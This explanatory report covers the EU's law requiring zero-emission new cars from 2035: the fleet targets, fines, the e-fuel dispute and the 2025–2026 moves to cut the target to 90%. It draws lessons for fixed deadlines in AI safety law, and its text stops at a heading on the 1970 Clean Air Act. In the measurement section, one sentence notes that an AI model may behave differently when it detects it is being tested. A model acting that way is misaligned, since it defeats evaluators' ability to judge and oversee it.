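# Fixed Future Dates for AI Safety Rules: Lessons from the EU's 2035 Car Deadline

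## What did the EU schedule for cars, and what would the AI equivalent be?

In 2023 the European Union (EU) adopted a law requiring new cars and vans to emit no carbon dioxide (CO2) from 1 January 2035, more than eleven years after the law took effect. A similar law for artificial intelligence (AI) might set a date in 2030 from which every developer of a powerful model would have to pass a set of safety tests before releasing it. Whether that would be wise depends a good deal on why legislators thought the car date was workable, and on how much of their reasoning applies to AI.

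The car law belongs to Fit for 55, a package of climate laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed on 14 July 2021. The package is named for its goal of cutting the EU's net greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, on the way to climate neutrality (no net emissions) in 2050. Staged dates appear throughout the package. For example, fuel suppliers at EU airports had to reach a 2% share of sustainable aviation fuel in 2025 and must reach 6% in 2030, with further steps up to 70% in 2050. The Commission proposed a companion law for trucks in February 2023. According to the European Parliament's *Deal on new rules to reduce CO2 emissions from trucks and buses*, it requires cuts of 45% for 2030 to 2034, 65% for 2035 to 2039 and 90% from 2040, and new city buses must reach zero emissions by 2035.

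### How the targets work

Legally, the 2035 rule is an amendment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/851* (2023) changed an older law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019), which already contained targets for 2025 and 2030. Legislators left the 2025 cut at 15%. They raised the 2030 cut from 37.5% to 55% for cars and from 31% to 50% for vans, and they added a new line: 100% for both from 2035. All of these percentages start from 2021. The European Commission also publishes the limits in grams of CO2 per kilometre:

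| Period | Cars: cut from 2021 | Cars: limit (g/km) | Vans: cut from 2021 | Vans: limit (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 15% | 93.6 | 15% | 153.9 |
| 2030–2034 | 55% | 49.5 | 50% | 90.6 |
| From 2035 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Each limit is a fleet-wide target that caps the average emissions of all new vehicles registered in the EU in a year, so no individual car has to meet it. Until 2035, a manufacturer can keep selling large petrol cars as long as it sells enough electric ones to bring its average down. If 70% of a maker's cars in 2030 have no tailpipe emissions, the other 30% can average 165 g/km and the maker still meets the 49.5 g/km limit. *CO2 emission standards for new passenger cars and vans* (Dornoff, 2023), a paper for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, points out that the law has no separate cap for combustion engines,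 so the allowance for the remaining ones grows as electric sales rise.

The 2021 starting point had to be set carefully because the EU was switching laboratory tests, and a car's official emissions depend on the test. On Dornoff's figures, the old limit of 95 g/km became a baseline of about 110 g/km under the new procedure, based on measured emissions. Using the higher values that manufacturers had declared would have raised the baseline to 118 g/km and the 2030 limit for cars from 49.5 to about 53 g/km. The Commission chose measured emissions to avoid inflating the starting point, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Negotiators agreed on the percentage cuts on 27 October 2022, before the starting point was final. The Commission had until 31 October to publish it, and in May 2023 Dornoff still gave the 110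 g/km as pending verification.

Each manufacturer then gets its own target. For cars from 2030 the formula is short:

manufacturer's target = fleet-wide target + a × (M − M0)

Here M is the average mass of the manufacturer's new cars, M0 is a reference mass for the whole market, which the Commission updates every two years, and a is a slope that determines how much mass affects the target. A maker whose cars average the reference mass gets the fleet-wide target. *CO2 emission standards for new cars and vans* (Erbach, 2023), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that under the curve of the time, the heavier a maker's cars were, the more CO2 they could emit per kilometre. Once the fleet-wide target approaches zero, the formula could produce a negative target for some makers, so legislators added a floor of 0 g/km.

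From 2025 to 2029, makers can also earn a bonus for selling electric cars. The Commission multiplies a maker's target by 1 + y − x, where y is the weighted share of zero- and low-emission vehicles in the maker's sales and x is a benchmark. The multiplier is limited to between 1.0 and 1.05. In 2019 legislators set x at 15% for cars, to apply from 2025. By 2022 the share across the market had already passed 20%, so the bonus was on course to loosen targets without requiring makers to sell a larger share of electric cars. Legislators raised x to 25%, but Dornoff doubts that even this will do much to speed up electric sales. If every maker reaches 30%, the bonus just raises the average limit from about 93 to about 98 g/km.

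Small manufacturers get easier terms. Those making fewer than 1,000 cars a year are exempt, those making up to 10,000 can apply for their own target until the end of 2035, and those making up to 300,000 can do so until 2028. Manufacturers can also form a pool that counts as one manufacturer, so a firm that sells too many petrol cars can pool with one that sells more electric cars than it needs to meet its target.

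A manufacturer that misses its target pays what the law calls an excess emissions premium:

premium = grams over the target × €95 × number of new vehicles registered

Suppose a manufacturer registers 500,000 new cars in a year and its average is 3 g/km over its limit. At €95 per excess g/km, it owes €285 for every car it registered, including electric ones, for a total of €142.5 million. The money goes into the general EU budget. The same formula still applies after 2035, so what newspaper headlines call a "ban" on combustion engines is strictly a charge on selling them. The German Öko-Institut's *FAQs on the phase-out of combustion engines in 2035 and electric mobility* likewise says that selling a new petrol or diesel car will incur a penalty unless an exemption applies. With the target at zero, a petrol car that emits 120 g/km adds €11,400 to its manufacturer's bill.

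### Why 2035

The European Commission arrived at 2035 by working back from 2050, when it wanted road transport emissions to be 90% lower. Its proposal assumed that cars stay on the road for 10 to 15 years on average, so for hardly any petrol cars to be left in 2050, sales of new ones have to stop around 2035. *Breakthrough for electric cars in EU?*, from the German broadcaster DW, puts the average lifespan at 14 years. It also puts the number of registered cars in the EU at about 250 million, none of which the rule covers, so the rule takes years to have its full effect. The Commission's *Revision of the CO2 standards for cars and vans* (2021) projected that emissions from all cars and vans on the road would be 56% to 66% below their 2005 level in 2035, and 83% to 89% below it in 2040, five years after the last ordinary sale of a combustion car.

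The other reason was investment. Carmakers plan models and factories years ahead, and suppliers and charging companies plan around the carmakers. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, defended the end date by saying "Otherwise there will be a lack of certainty", as quoted in InsideEVs' *European Commission Proposes Ban For ICE Cars From 2035 On*. For the same reason, the Commission kept the targets five years apart, as the industry had asked in the public consultation, and left the 2025 target alone because the cars for 2025 were already in development.

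The reactions to the proposal that Erbach collected were mixed. ACEA, the carmakers' association, thought it premature to fix a target for 2035 and doubted that there would be enough charging points even for 2030. The suppliers' association, CLEPA, claimed that an electric-only approach would eliminate half a million jobs. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, wanted a tougher target, with a cut of 80% by 2030. The ICCT welcomed the proposal and said it had already prompted most carmakers to announce a switch to electric vehicles. Registrations under the earlier target are better evidence than announcements that targets affect sales. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 3.5% of new registrations in 2019 to about 11% in 2020, the year the 95 g/km limit began to apply. Some countries also subsidised buyers in that period, so the limit does not explain the whole increase.

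The legislators of 2023 already knew that carmakers could build cars without tailpipe emissions, because they had sold more than half a million fully electric cars in the EU in 2020. The law required manufacturers to sell many more of these cars, not to invent them. The open questions were about price, charging and demand.

### Passing the law, and the quarrel over e-fuels

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect every five years, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must then agree on a single text. Each settles its own position, their negotiators work out a compromise in meetings with the Commission (the "trilogue"), and both bodies vote on the result. A regulation then binds companies directly, without the need for national laws. The Commission can later add or change details through delegated acts, which Parliament or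 the Council can block.

The car law took 22 months to go from proposal to entry into force, or 30 months counting from the start of the public consultation in November 2020. Parliament adopted its position on 8 June 2022 and the Council followed on 29 June. After the October deal, Parliament approved the final text on 14 February 2023 by 340 votes to 279, with 21 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Fit for 55* records the vote and quotes Jan Huitema, the member in charge of the file, promising that the targets would "create clarity for the car industry". The majority was fairly narrow for a rule that has to survive the elections of 2024, 2029 and 2034 before it applies.

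The only remaining step was a Council vote scheduled for 7 March, which should have been a formality. On 28 February, Volker Wissing, Germany's transport minister, announced that Germany would oppose the text unless the Commission proposed a way to register new cars running on e-fuels after 2035. Three days later, the member states' ambassadors postponed the vote, Agence Europe reported.

E-fuels are synthetic fuels made from captured CO2 and hydrogen. An engine burning them still emits CO2, but only as much as was captured to make them, so supporters call them carbon neutral. RTÉ listed Porsche and Ferrari among the backers, while Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Ford were betting on batteries. Recital 11, a non-binding part of the preamble, already contained a promise that the Commission would propose a way to register vehicles running only on CO2-neutral fuels after 2035, "outside the scope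 of the fleet standards". Germany wanted this to include ordinary cars, but Dornoff notes that one could read the wording as covering only vehicles that the targets never applied to, such as ambulances and armoured cars.

The technical case for the exemption was weak. Driving a kilometre on e-fuel takes more than four times as much electricity as driving it on a battery, by Dornoff's account. No on-board sensor could yet tell e-fuel from fossil fuel, so owners would have the means and a strong motive to cheat. In DW's *German bid to tweak EU gas car phase-out peeves partners* (2023), the policy analyst Elisabetta Cornago cited studies in which e-fuels could power less than 5% of the EU's fleet in 2035. She worried more that if Germany could go back on an agreement at this stage, other countries could too. Bruno Le Maire, then France's finance minister, complained that an industry that was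 supposed to put everything into electrification was getting mixed messages. The Commission had made much the same argument in 2021, when it refused to let renewable fuels count towards the targets because this would reduce planning certainty for manufacturers.

DW's *Germany strikes deal with EU on combustion engine phase-out* (2023) dates the deal to 25 March. The BBC's *New cars sold in EU must be zero-emission from 2035* reports that the Council adopted the law three days later, with Poland voting against and Italy, Bulgaria and Romania abstaining. The 100% target stayed. In return, the Commission promised a new vehicle category for cars that run only on e-fuels and then, in autumn 2023, a delegated act on how such cars would count. Erbach reports that if Parliament or the Council rejected that act, the Commission planned to try another route, such as revising the regulation itself. The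 Commission's own climate department, DG CLIMA (2023), gave a negative opinion on the draft rules for the new category.

The 2035 deadline did not change in 2023, but what it required of carmakers became less certain. For anyone who relies on a fixed date as a signal to investors, that episode probably matters more than the small number of e-fuel cars involved would suggest.

### The built-in reviews

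Germany forced the issue outside the law's timetable, but the law also schedules its own reviews. Under Article 14a, the Commission must report on progress towards zero-emission driving by 31 December 2025 and every two years after that. The article lists twelve topics for these reports, including the affordability of electric cars, charging points, jobs, the second-hand market and the potential of alternative fuels. Article 15 also requires a full review in 2026, in which the Commission must assess progress towards the 2035 target. It must take account of technological developments (the text specifically mentions plug-in hybrids) and of whether the transition is economically viable and socially fair. It must then decide whether the target needs review and, "where appropriate", attach a proposal to amend the law.

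A review clause of this sort does not itself change the target. Parliament and the Council must pass any amendment, as they did the original law, and if they cannot agree, the 100% target applies on 1 January 2035 as written. The target's defenders can therefore keep it by preventing a majority for loosening it.

A review can either strengthen or weaken a rule. The original text of *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) also contained a clause for a 2023 review, requiring the Commission to consider binding targets for 2035 and 2040. The Commission acted two years early, which led to the 100% target. The next review has instead led to a December 2025 proposal to lower the cut to 90%. Legislators had yet to adopt it when the European Hydrogen Observatory's *CO2 emission performance standards for passenger cars and light commercial vehicles* (2026) was updated in August.

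The EU institutions also negotiated the date of the review. According to Erbach, the Commission proposed 2028, Parliament's environment committee wanted 2027, and the final text set 2026. A statement that the Council of the European Union (2023) published with the final vote already called for a "rigorous and credible review of the targets in 2026". An early review gives carmakers time to adjust if the target changes, but it also gave a manufacturer deciding on a factory in 2024 good reason to wait two years for the outcome.

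### The same design for AI

An AI version of this law would need an equivalent for each of its parts. The closest thing to an emissions test is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might check whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or whether it stays honest when a lie would finish the task faster. A capability threshold would replace the gram limit, setting the level of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards are required. Because ability is hard to measure, some laws use training compute as a stand-in. This is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The rules discussed here mostly concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

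Some parts of the car law would not suit AI. Averaging works for CO2 because a gram does the same harm whichever car emits it. An AI limit would have to apply to each model separately, because nine harmless models do not offset a tenth that helps someone build a weapon. A price per gram also makes sense because each gram does the same harm. Catastrophic harms from AI are not interchangeable in this way, so a price fits them badly, and the natural sanction is to withhold permission to release the model.

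Measurement is also harder for AI, and it was not easy for cars. Emissions on the road differ enough from emissions in the laboratory that legislators ordered the Commission to track the gap every year and to publish, by the end of 2026, a method for correcting manufacturers' figures from 2030 onward. Evaluators of AI models have no agreed unit of measurement, and a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested.

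The EU chose 2035 based on its climate goal for 2050 and the lifespan of a car. AI has no obvious equivalent of either. Nobody has a target year for AI safety to count back from, and a developer can replace a model in far less time than Europeans need to replace 250 million cars. A legislator who writes "2030" into an AI law is guessing what models and tests will look like by then. The Commission also had to guess about batteries and buyers, but it already knew what a zero-emission car would be.

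The car law uses a fixed date, a calendar day in the text on which the obligation starts whatever has happened by then. A law can instead use a conditional start, where the obligation begins only after a stated event, such as a regulator's finding that the testing standards are ready. The risk is that the event never happens and the obligation never starts. Drafters can guard against this with a long-stop date, the latest day on which the obligation can start, even if the event has not happened. An AI law could, for example, require outside evaluation of new models six months after the regulator approves a standard, and from 1 January 2030 at the latest. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set fixed dates, some of which the EU has since postponed.

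Dates written in advance can fail in two ways, and people who argue about them often consider only one. One is that the date arrives before companies have the means to comply. ACEA feared that manufacturers would have to sell electric cars to people with nowhere to charge them. The AI equivalent would be a requirement to have models tested by accredited evaluators that takes effect before any evaluator is accredited. Companies then break the law through no fault of their own, regulators don't enforce it, or legislators postpone it.

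A rule is outdated if technology has advanced beyond its content by the time the rule applies. The 15% benchmark for electric cars came close to being outdated. The AI equivalent might be a list of tests from 2026 that are useless for evaluating the models of 2030, or a FLOP threshold that misses dangerous models because developers have learned to train them with less compute. This failure attracts less attention because everybody can comply with an outdated rule, so nobody complains.

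Postponement is the usual remedy when a deadline comes too early, but it makes an outdated rule worse, because the technology keeps changing during the delay. An AI law could have both problems at once, with standards that are late and thresholds that are already out of date. The reviews in the car law are of limited use as a model. Most of the matters listed in Article 14a concern whether buyers, workers and charging networks can keep up with the targets, which is sensible to check when the product changes slowly and factories and streets have to change with it. An AI law would also need checks on whether its targets still fit the technology, and more often than every two years.

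## Has the 2035 date held?

As of 7 December 2026, the law still required new cars and vans in the EU to emit no CO2 from 1 January 2035. Since 2023, Parliament and the Council had changed only one part of the schedule, the accounting for 2025 to 2027. But the 100% target is in serious political trouble. The Commission, Parliament's environment committee and the country chairing the Council have each proposed a lower one, and the debate is now mostly about how far to lower it and on what conditions.

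### The 2025 target goes first

The limit for cars fell to 93.6 g/km in January 2025, and carmakers warned of fines of about €15 billion. Buyers in the EU registered about 10.6 million new cars in 2024, so at €95 per gram per car, every gram over the limit would cost the industry about €1 billion. Fines of €15 billion would therefore require average emissions of almost 109 g/km. New cars had already averaged about 107 g/km in 2023, so fines would reach that total only if carmakers made no improvement on the 2023 average in 2025.

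On 1 April 2025, the Commission proposed softening the law. Parliament approved the change on 8 May by 458 votes to 101, with 14 abstentions, and the Council did so too before the end of the month. The process took two months, compared with 22 for the original law.

Manufacturers now have to meet the target on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of in each year. Under the old rules, a manufacturer with a limit of 93.6 g/km whose cars averaged 99.6 g/km in 2025 would have owed €570 for every car it registered that year. Now it owes nothing if its average falls to 93.6 in 2026 and 87.6 in 2027, assuming steady sales.

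The gram limit didn't change, and a maker that uses the extra time has to make up for it later. But the makers that had prepared for 2025 still lost something, because a company ahead of the limit can charge rivals to join its pool, and a place in the pool is worth less when those rivals get two more years. Volvo Cars, which was on course to comply, had argued against the relief.

### From 100% to 90%

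On 16 December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a much bigger change. Its package for the car industry included a revision of the CO2 standards "to help manufacturers meet their 2035 targets", mainly by lowering those targets. According to the Council's progress report of 15 June 2026, the proposal would lower the required 2035 cut from 100% to 90% for both cars and vans, and the 2030 cut for vans from 50% to 40%. The 2030 cut for cars would stay at 55%, but manufacturers could average their results over 2030 to 2032. Until 2034 they would also get "super credits" for small electric cars made in the EU, so that each counts as more than one car in the maker's average.

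From 2035, manufacturers would have to offset the remaining 10% of emissions with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU (up to 7 percentage points) and renewable fuels (up to 3). This allowed the Commission to present the proposal as climate neutral. The proposal set no later year for a 100% cut in tailpipe emissions, so if Parliament and the Council adopted it, the EU would drop its end date for combustion engines rather than postpone it.

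The offsets drew objections from both sides. *Einordnung EU Automotive Package* (2026), a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the 10% allowance gives carmakers no real relief, because they must offset all of it and the credits start too late. Some governments also wanted the 90% target without conditions, or with only partial offsets. Others doubted that the credits would cut emissions as much as the existing target, and feared that cars would take renewable fuel away from ships and aircraft, which have few alternatives.

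By June 2026 the governments still disagreed widely about the targets. Many had no final position, some wanted to go below 90%, and others wanted to keep 100%. Seven countries had just urged the Commission to resist further weakening, according to Euronews' *Seven EU countries push Brussels to stick to car emission rules* (2026).

### France changes sides

In October 2025, France was one of the target's main defenders. Responding to Germany and Italy, which wanted to delay or dilute the target, the French and Spanish governments wrote that the review should "preserve the 2035 cap", according to electrive's *France and Spain hold the line on 2035 combustion phase-out* (2025). By July 2026, France was ready to relax the phase-out as part of a joint plan with Germany for industry, according to Semafor's *France, Germany are hatching plans to revive auto industry* (2026). Volkswagen was then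 considering 100,000 job cuts.

*France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout* (Amelang, 2026) cites German press reports that Berlin would support strict "Buy European" rules for public subsidies and tenders in exchange for French support on cars. The two governments concluded the deal on 15 October. *Industrie automobile : qui sont les gagnants et les perdants de l'accord franco-allemand* (Leroy, 2026) describes it as a compromise on environmental standards in return for stricter requirements to produce in Europe. France changed its position on the 2035 target to get something else it wanted from Germany, and the trade had little to do with whether carmakers could reach 100% that year.

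Parliament's environment committee went further on 4 November, voting 48 to 30, with two abstentions, for a cut of 87.5% for cars. Manufacturers could use low-carbon steel to offset up to another 7.5% of the 2021 level, for a total of 95%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). For vans, the committee wants cuts of 35% in 2030 and 80% in 2035. In *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035*, Leroy (2026) judges this text more favourable to carmakers than the Franco-German deal.

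Padeanu's *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035* reported in October that the numbers came from a compromise between the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats, and the liberal Renew Europe. The last two had supplied most of the votes for the 100% target in 2023. Euronews' *MEPs deal another blow to Green Deal with softer car emissions targets* (2026) calls the result a U-turn after heavy pressure from the car industry and national governments.

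Neither the full Parliament nor the Council has settled its position yet. Parliament is due to vote in December, according to *European lawmakers push to weaken car CO2 emissions targets* (Blenkinsop, 2026). In the Council, Ireland, which holds the rotating presidency, circulated a new draft on 5 December and hoped the member states' ambassadors would agree on it on 9 December. According to Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice*, which cites Bloomberg, the draft includes a 90% cut, super credits for electric cars made in Europe, and more time to reach key targets. Manufacturers could also make 4% of their vehicles run only on sustainable fuels.

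The new plans would also drop the requirement to offset the remaining 10%, according to Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026). A year earlier, the Commission had relied on that requirement to call its proposal climate neutral.

Once both bodies have a position, their negotiators still have to agree on one text. The drafts are at 87.5% and 90%, so they are unlikely to return to 100%. If the talks failed, however, the 100% target would apply.

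### What 90% permits

The ICCT's baseline for cars is about 110 g/km, so a 90% cut leaves a fleet-wide limit of 11 g/km and an 87.5% cut leaves 13.75 g/km. The versions compare as follows:

| Text | Cut for cars in 2035 | Limit (g/km) | Offsets | Left after full offsets (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | 100% | 0 | None | 0 |
| Commission, December 2025 | 90% | 11 | Steel and renewable fuels, for the whole remainder | 0 |
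| Environment committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | 13.75 | Steel, up to 8.25 g/km | 5.5 |
| Irish presidency, December 2026 | 90% | 11 | None required, according to Euronews | 11 |

The 11 g/km limit is an average across a maker's cars, so a maker can still sell some petrol cars, even though each emits far more than that. If its petrol cars emit 120 g/km and the rest emit nothing, petrol cars can be about 9% of its sales. At 13.75 g/km, they can be about 11%. Under the law in force, a maker with the 9% share could still sell its cars in 2035, but it would owe €1,045 for each car it registered.

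Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and a combustion engine, could take a larger share. Their official emissions depend on a "utility factor", the estimated share of distance driven on electricity. In a simplified example, a plug-in emits 150 g/km when its engine runs. If officials assume 80% electric driving, the car counts as 30 g/km, and plug-ins could make up 37% of a maker's sales within an 11 g/km limit. If they assume 60%, the car counts as 60 g/km and the share falls to 18%.

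This is why carmakers care so much about the factor, technical as it seems. The EU had already decided to tighten it from 29 November 2026 to bring it closer to real driving. The German carmakers' association, VDA (2026), called suspending this change, together with recognising cars that run only on renewable fuels, "the right and decisive elements" for the negotiations. A government could agree to the suspension without changing the 90% figure, and few voters would notice.

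### Did the technology, the market or the politics fall short?

Carmakers could build electric cars. Battery-electric models made up just over half of new car registrations in Denmark in 2024 but only about 4% in Italy, even though buyers in both countries had much the same models to choose from. Denmark taxes the purchase of petrol cars heavily and electric cars lightly, and its drivers are richer than Italy's.

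ACEA's registration figures for the EU as a whole show slow and uneven growth:

| Year | Battery-electric share of new cars | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.9% | |
| 2020 | 5.4% | The 95 g/km limit takes effect for 95% of each maker's cars |
| 2021 | 9.1% | The limit covers all cars |
| 2022 | 12.1% | |
| 2023 | 14.6% | Germany ends its purchase subsidy in December |
| 2024 | 13.6% | |
| 2025 | 17.4% | The limit falls to 93.6 g/km |

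To rise steadily from 17.4% in 2025 to 100% in 2035, the EU's share of zero-emission cars would have to grow by 8.3 percentage points a year. The largest annual gain so far was 3.8 points, in 2025. The 2030 target requires about the same pace of 8.3 points a year, because a maker whose remaining petrol cars average 120 g/km needs about 59% zero-emission cars to get its overall average down to 49.5 g/km. Plug-in hybrids would reduce that somewhat. Sales of new products often start slowly and then speed up, so steady growth is a harsh standard. In Denmark the share rose from about 21% in 2022 to just over 51% in 2024, almost twice as fast as the EU would need.

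ACEA's best argument is that the law fines carmakers for decisions other people make. A manufacturer can offer an electric car, but it can't install a charger in a Polish apartment block or cut the price of Italian electricity. ACEA counted about 630,000 public charging points in the EU at the end of 2023. The Commission estimates that the EU needs 3.5 million by 2030, or about 410,000 new ones a year. In 2023 the EU added about 150,000. About three in five were in the Netherlands, Germany and France. Subsidies matter as well. Registrations of electric cars in Germany fell by 27% in 2024, after the country ended its purchase subsidy.

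The ICCT instead concludes from the same years that carmakers tend to hold back until a limit takes effect and then catch up quickly. In 2019 new cars averaged about 122 g/km, 27 g/km above the limit for the following year, and in 2020 the average fell by about 12%. Extra credits for electric cars covered part of the gap, so the catch-up was less dramatic than it looks. Still, the gap before the 2025 limit was only half as large. The table fits this account reasonably well, since the share rose in 2020 and 2021, slipped in 2024 when there was no new limit to meet, and rose again in 2025. But Germany's subsidy ended just before the 2024 slump, which may explain part of it.

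Carmakers also released cheaper electric models shortly before the 2025 limit took effect or in its first months. Citroën launched its electric C3 at €23,300, and Renault launched an electric Renault 5 at about €25,000. Transport & Environment infers that manufacturers time their affordable models for the year they need the sales. If so, high prices before a deadline are weak evidence that the deadline is impossible to meet.

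European carmakers do face Chinese competition, and both sides cite it. Supporters of a lower target want European carmakers to earn money on combustion cars while they catch up on electric ones. Opponents reply that Chinese carmakers are strongest in electric cars, so selling more petrol cars in Europe won't help European carmakers catch up. Critics of the Franco-German deal, including Transport & Environment, warned that the EU could fall behind in batteries and in bidirectional charging, which lets a parked car feed electricity back into the grid. Katharina Dröge of the German Greens said the deal was causing "chaos and uncertainty for the market and consumers", according to Clean Energy Wire's *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (2026).

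The industry's troubles are also broader than the 2035 rule. Ford recently announced that it would stop making cars in Germany in mid-2028. Income Magazine reports that Ford blamed energy prices and labour costs as well as burdensome regulation. A 90% target would not lower energy prices or labour costs.

The EPP Group, whose Italian member Massimiliano Salini is in charge of the file in Parliament, argues on principle that a climate law should set the result and let engineers choose the means. A tailpipe limit ignores the emissions from making a car's steel, for example, and credits for cleaner steel would count them. Governments in the Council were fairly open to this idea. But the EU's carbon market already caps emissions from steelworks. When a carmaker buys cleaner steel, the steelmaker needs fewer emission allowances and can sell the spare ones to another polluter, so part of the saving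 may disappear.

Slow sales were a problem for the 100% target, but they don't explain the change to 90% well. Under a 90% cut, electric cars would still need to reach about 91% of sales by 2035 if the rest were petrol cars emitting 120 g/km. Their share would have to rise by 7.3 points a year instead of 8.3, and a market that can't manage the faster rise probably can't manage the slower one. The Commission also left the 2030 cut for cars at 55%, although that target comes five years sooner. The last tenth of buyers, such as people who tow heavy loads or live far from a charger, may well be much the hardest to convert, but nobody needed to settle that nine years ahead.

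Politics looks like the main cause of the challenge to the 2035 date, with market conditions used as the argument. The fear was that 2035 would be too early, which nobody could know in 2025. A 2030 deadline for mandatory AI evaluations could likewise be dropped in 2027 because of a forecast that the evaluators won't be ready, even if they would have been.

### What the date achieved

Even critics of the 2035 date concede that companies invested heavily in electric cars. VDA (2025), which asked for more flexibility, said that German manufacturers and suppliers "have invested billions in ramping up e-mobility" and called electric driving the main route to climate neutrality. It is hard to say how much of this investment the 2035 date caused, because companies had other reasons to invest. Missing the 2020 and 2025 limits would bring fines within a few years, governments were paying subsidies,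 and carmakers also had to compete in China, where electric sales grew much faster.

Ford had promised to sell only electric cars in Europe by 2030, and Volvo had promised to do the same worldwide. Both abandoned these goals in 2024, when the EU's 100% target was fully in force and the Commission hadn't yet proposed to change it. The distant date doesn't seem to have constrained companies much. There is better evidence that the nearer limits did, because sales shifted in the years when they took effect.

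### Another climate date moves

Fit for 55 also created a second carbon market, ETS2, for fuels burned in cars and buildings. Fuel suppliers were due to start buying an allowance for each tonne of CO2 in 2027, but in December 2025 Parliament and Council negotiators agreed to delay this until 2028 as part of a deal on the EU's 2040 climate target. Suppliers had the means to comply, since they had been required to monitor their emissions from 2025, although nearly all member states had been late in writing the rules into national law. Governments were mainly worried about household bills. At €45 a tonne, the price around which the law releases extra allowances, a litre of petrol would cost about 10 cents more.

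The original law already allowed for a price shock by postponing the market's start to 2028 if gas or oil became exceptionally expensive in the first half of 2026. The negotiators agreed on the delay before that period began, without waiting to see whether prices would meet the condition. The delay also makes the car target slightly harder to meet, because more expensive petrol would have given drivers another reason to buy an electric car.

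### Did the review invite the weakening?

The Commission proposed its amendment ahead of schedule. The law called for a full review in 2026, but after talks with the industry the Commission promised in March 2025 to speed it up, and it published the proposal that December. It is less clear whether the Commission also met the deadline of 31 December 2025 for its first progress report under Article 14a. The Council's progress report lists the other proposals in the December package but doesn't mention an Article 14a report. The order matters because the Article 14a report was supposed to inform any decision to change the target.

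Opponents of the 2035 date organised around the scheduled review. The German coalition agreed a common position on it in November 2025, and the VDA immediately told the government to push for flexibility in Brussels "with a strong and unified voice". Defenders of the date also prepared for the review, which is why France and Spain wrote their letter.

But the record doesn't support blaming the review clause alone, and leaving it out would probably not have saved the target. Germany extracted its promise on e-fuels in 2023 with no review under way. The averaging for 2025 to 2027 came through a separate amendment, and the ETS2 delay through a deal on another law. An earlier review had produced the 100% target. In these few cases, the direction of change depended on who had a majority at the time, and a majority that wanted to loosen a date found a way with or without a scheduled review.

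The Commission now proposes to hold the next review in 2035, the year the target takes effect. Some governments consider that too late, while others see no need for an earlier review.

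## What happened when earlier laws set dates before the technology existed?

European carmakers were already selling electric cars when the EU wrote its 2035 deadline into law. An AI law that required reliable tests for dangerous abilities by 2030 would be more demanding, because nobody yet knows how to build some of those tests. American lawmakers and regulators have set requirements like this since at least 1970. Three well-documented examples are exhaust limits for cars, electric cars in California and automatic braking on the railways. Industry missed the first deadline in all three cases, but in two of them it did most or all of what the law required about five years late.

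### Why a firm might invest, and why it might wait

A technology-forcing rule requires a level of performance that no product on the market yet reaches. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines it a little more narrowly, as a rule that leaves the choice of technology open and sets a limit that some technology has already shown it could meet in an experiment or a pilot. American officials once thought they needed far more than a pilot before they could regulate. When a Los Angeles County supervisor wanted to require emission controls on cars in the 1950s, the county's lawyer told him to wait until a satisfactory device was "perfected and available on the market". Carmakers had little reason to perfect one, because it would have made their cars more expensive without making them any better for the buyer, and a company that fitted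 it alone would have lost sales to the others.

A binding date changes this, because every competitor faces the same cost at the same time and suppliers can count on a market. If the date is some years off, firms can also try several designs before they commit to one. But firms know that a legislature can always change its own law.

Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, considers a firm that can improve its product either early, through research, or just before the deadline, through rushed changes that cost more. If the firm has done little by the deadline, enforcement would be very expensive for everyone, so a sensible government backs down. A firm that foresees this does nothing. Kleit calls that conclusion logical but "apparently untrue", since carmakers did install pollution controls in the 1970s.

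His explanation is that a firm can't be sure of getting relief. The agency in charge wants to enforce the rule, because it answers to the legislators who fought for it, and the president may or may not manage to overrule the agency. Call the firm's estimate of the chance of relief p. In Kleit's model, costs rise with the square of the improvement, at a rate a for early work and b for late work. The share of the ideal early investment that the firm makes is then:

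k = (1 − p)(a + b) / (a + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the same improvement costs three times as much late as early. A firm that is certain of relief from the deadline invests nothing. If it puts the chance of relief at 90%, it makes 31% of the ideal investment, and at 50% it makes 80%. These percentages are only illustrations, because real politics is messier. But they suggest that a government doesn't need to convince firms that the date is immovable, only to keep them from being nearly certain that it will move.

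An overly strict rule makes that harder. *Technology Forcing*, a 1990 legal commentary, warns that when regulators go too far, firms can "count upon somebody stepping in". Firms can also time their requests for relief. Kleit writes that American carmakers asked for relief from fuel-economy standards in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only as the model years began. By then it was too late for new engineering, and the carmakers could have complied only by restricting which cars they sold.

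Firms may hold back inventions so that the regulator lowers the standard, but competition can give them a reason to innovate. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, explains that a firm ahead of its rivals gains from a strict standard because it raises their costs more than its own. Whirlpool, for example, developed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher rules. In Puller's model, this second motive can be strong enough that a regulator who can't commit to a standard gets more clean technology than one who can. The motive exists only if a firm is ahead and expects to profit from its lead, which is why Volvo objected when the EU gave its rivals more time.

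### The Clean Air Act of 1970

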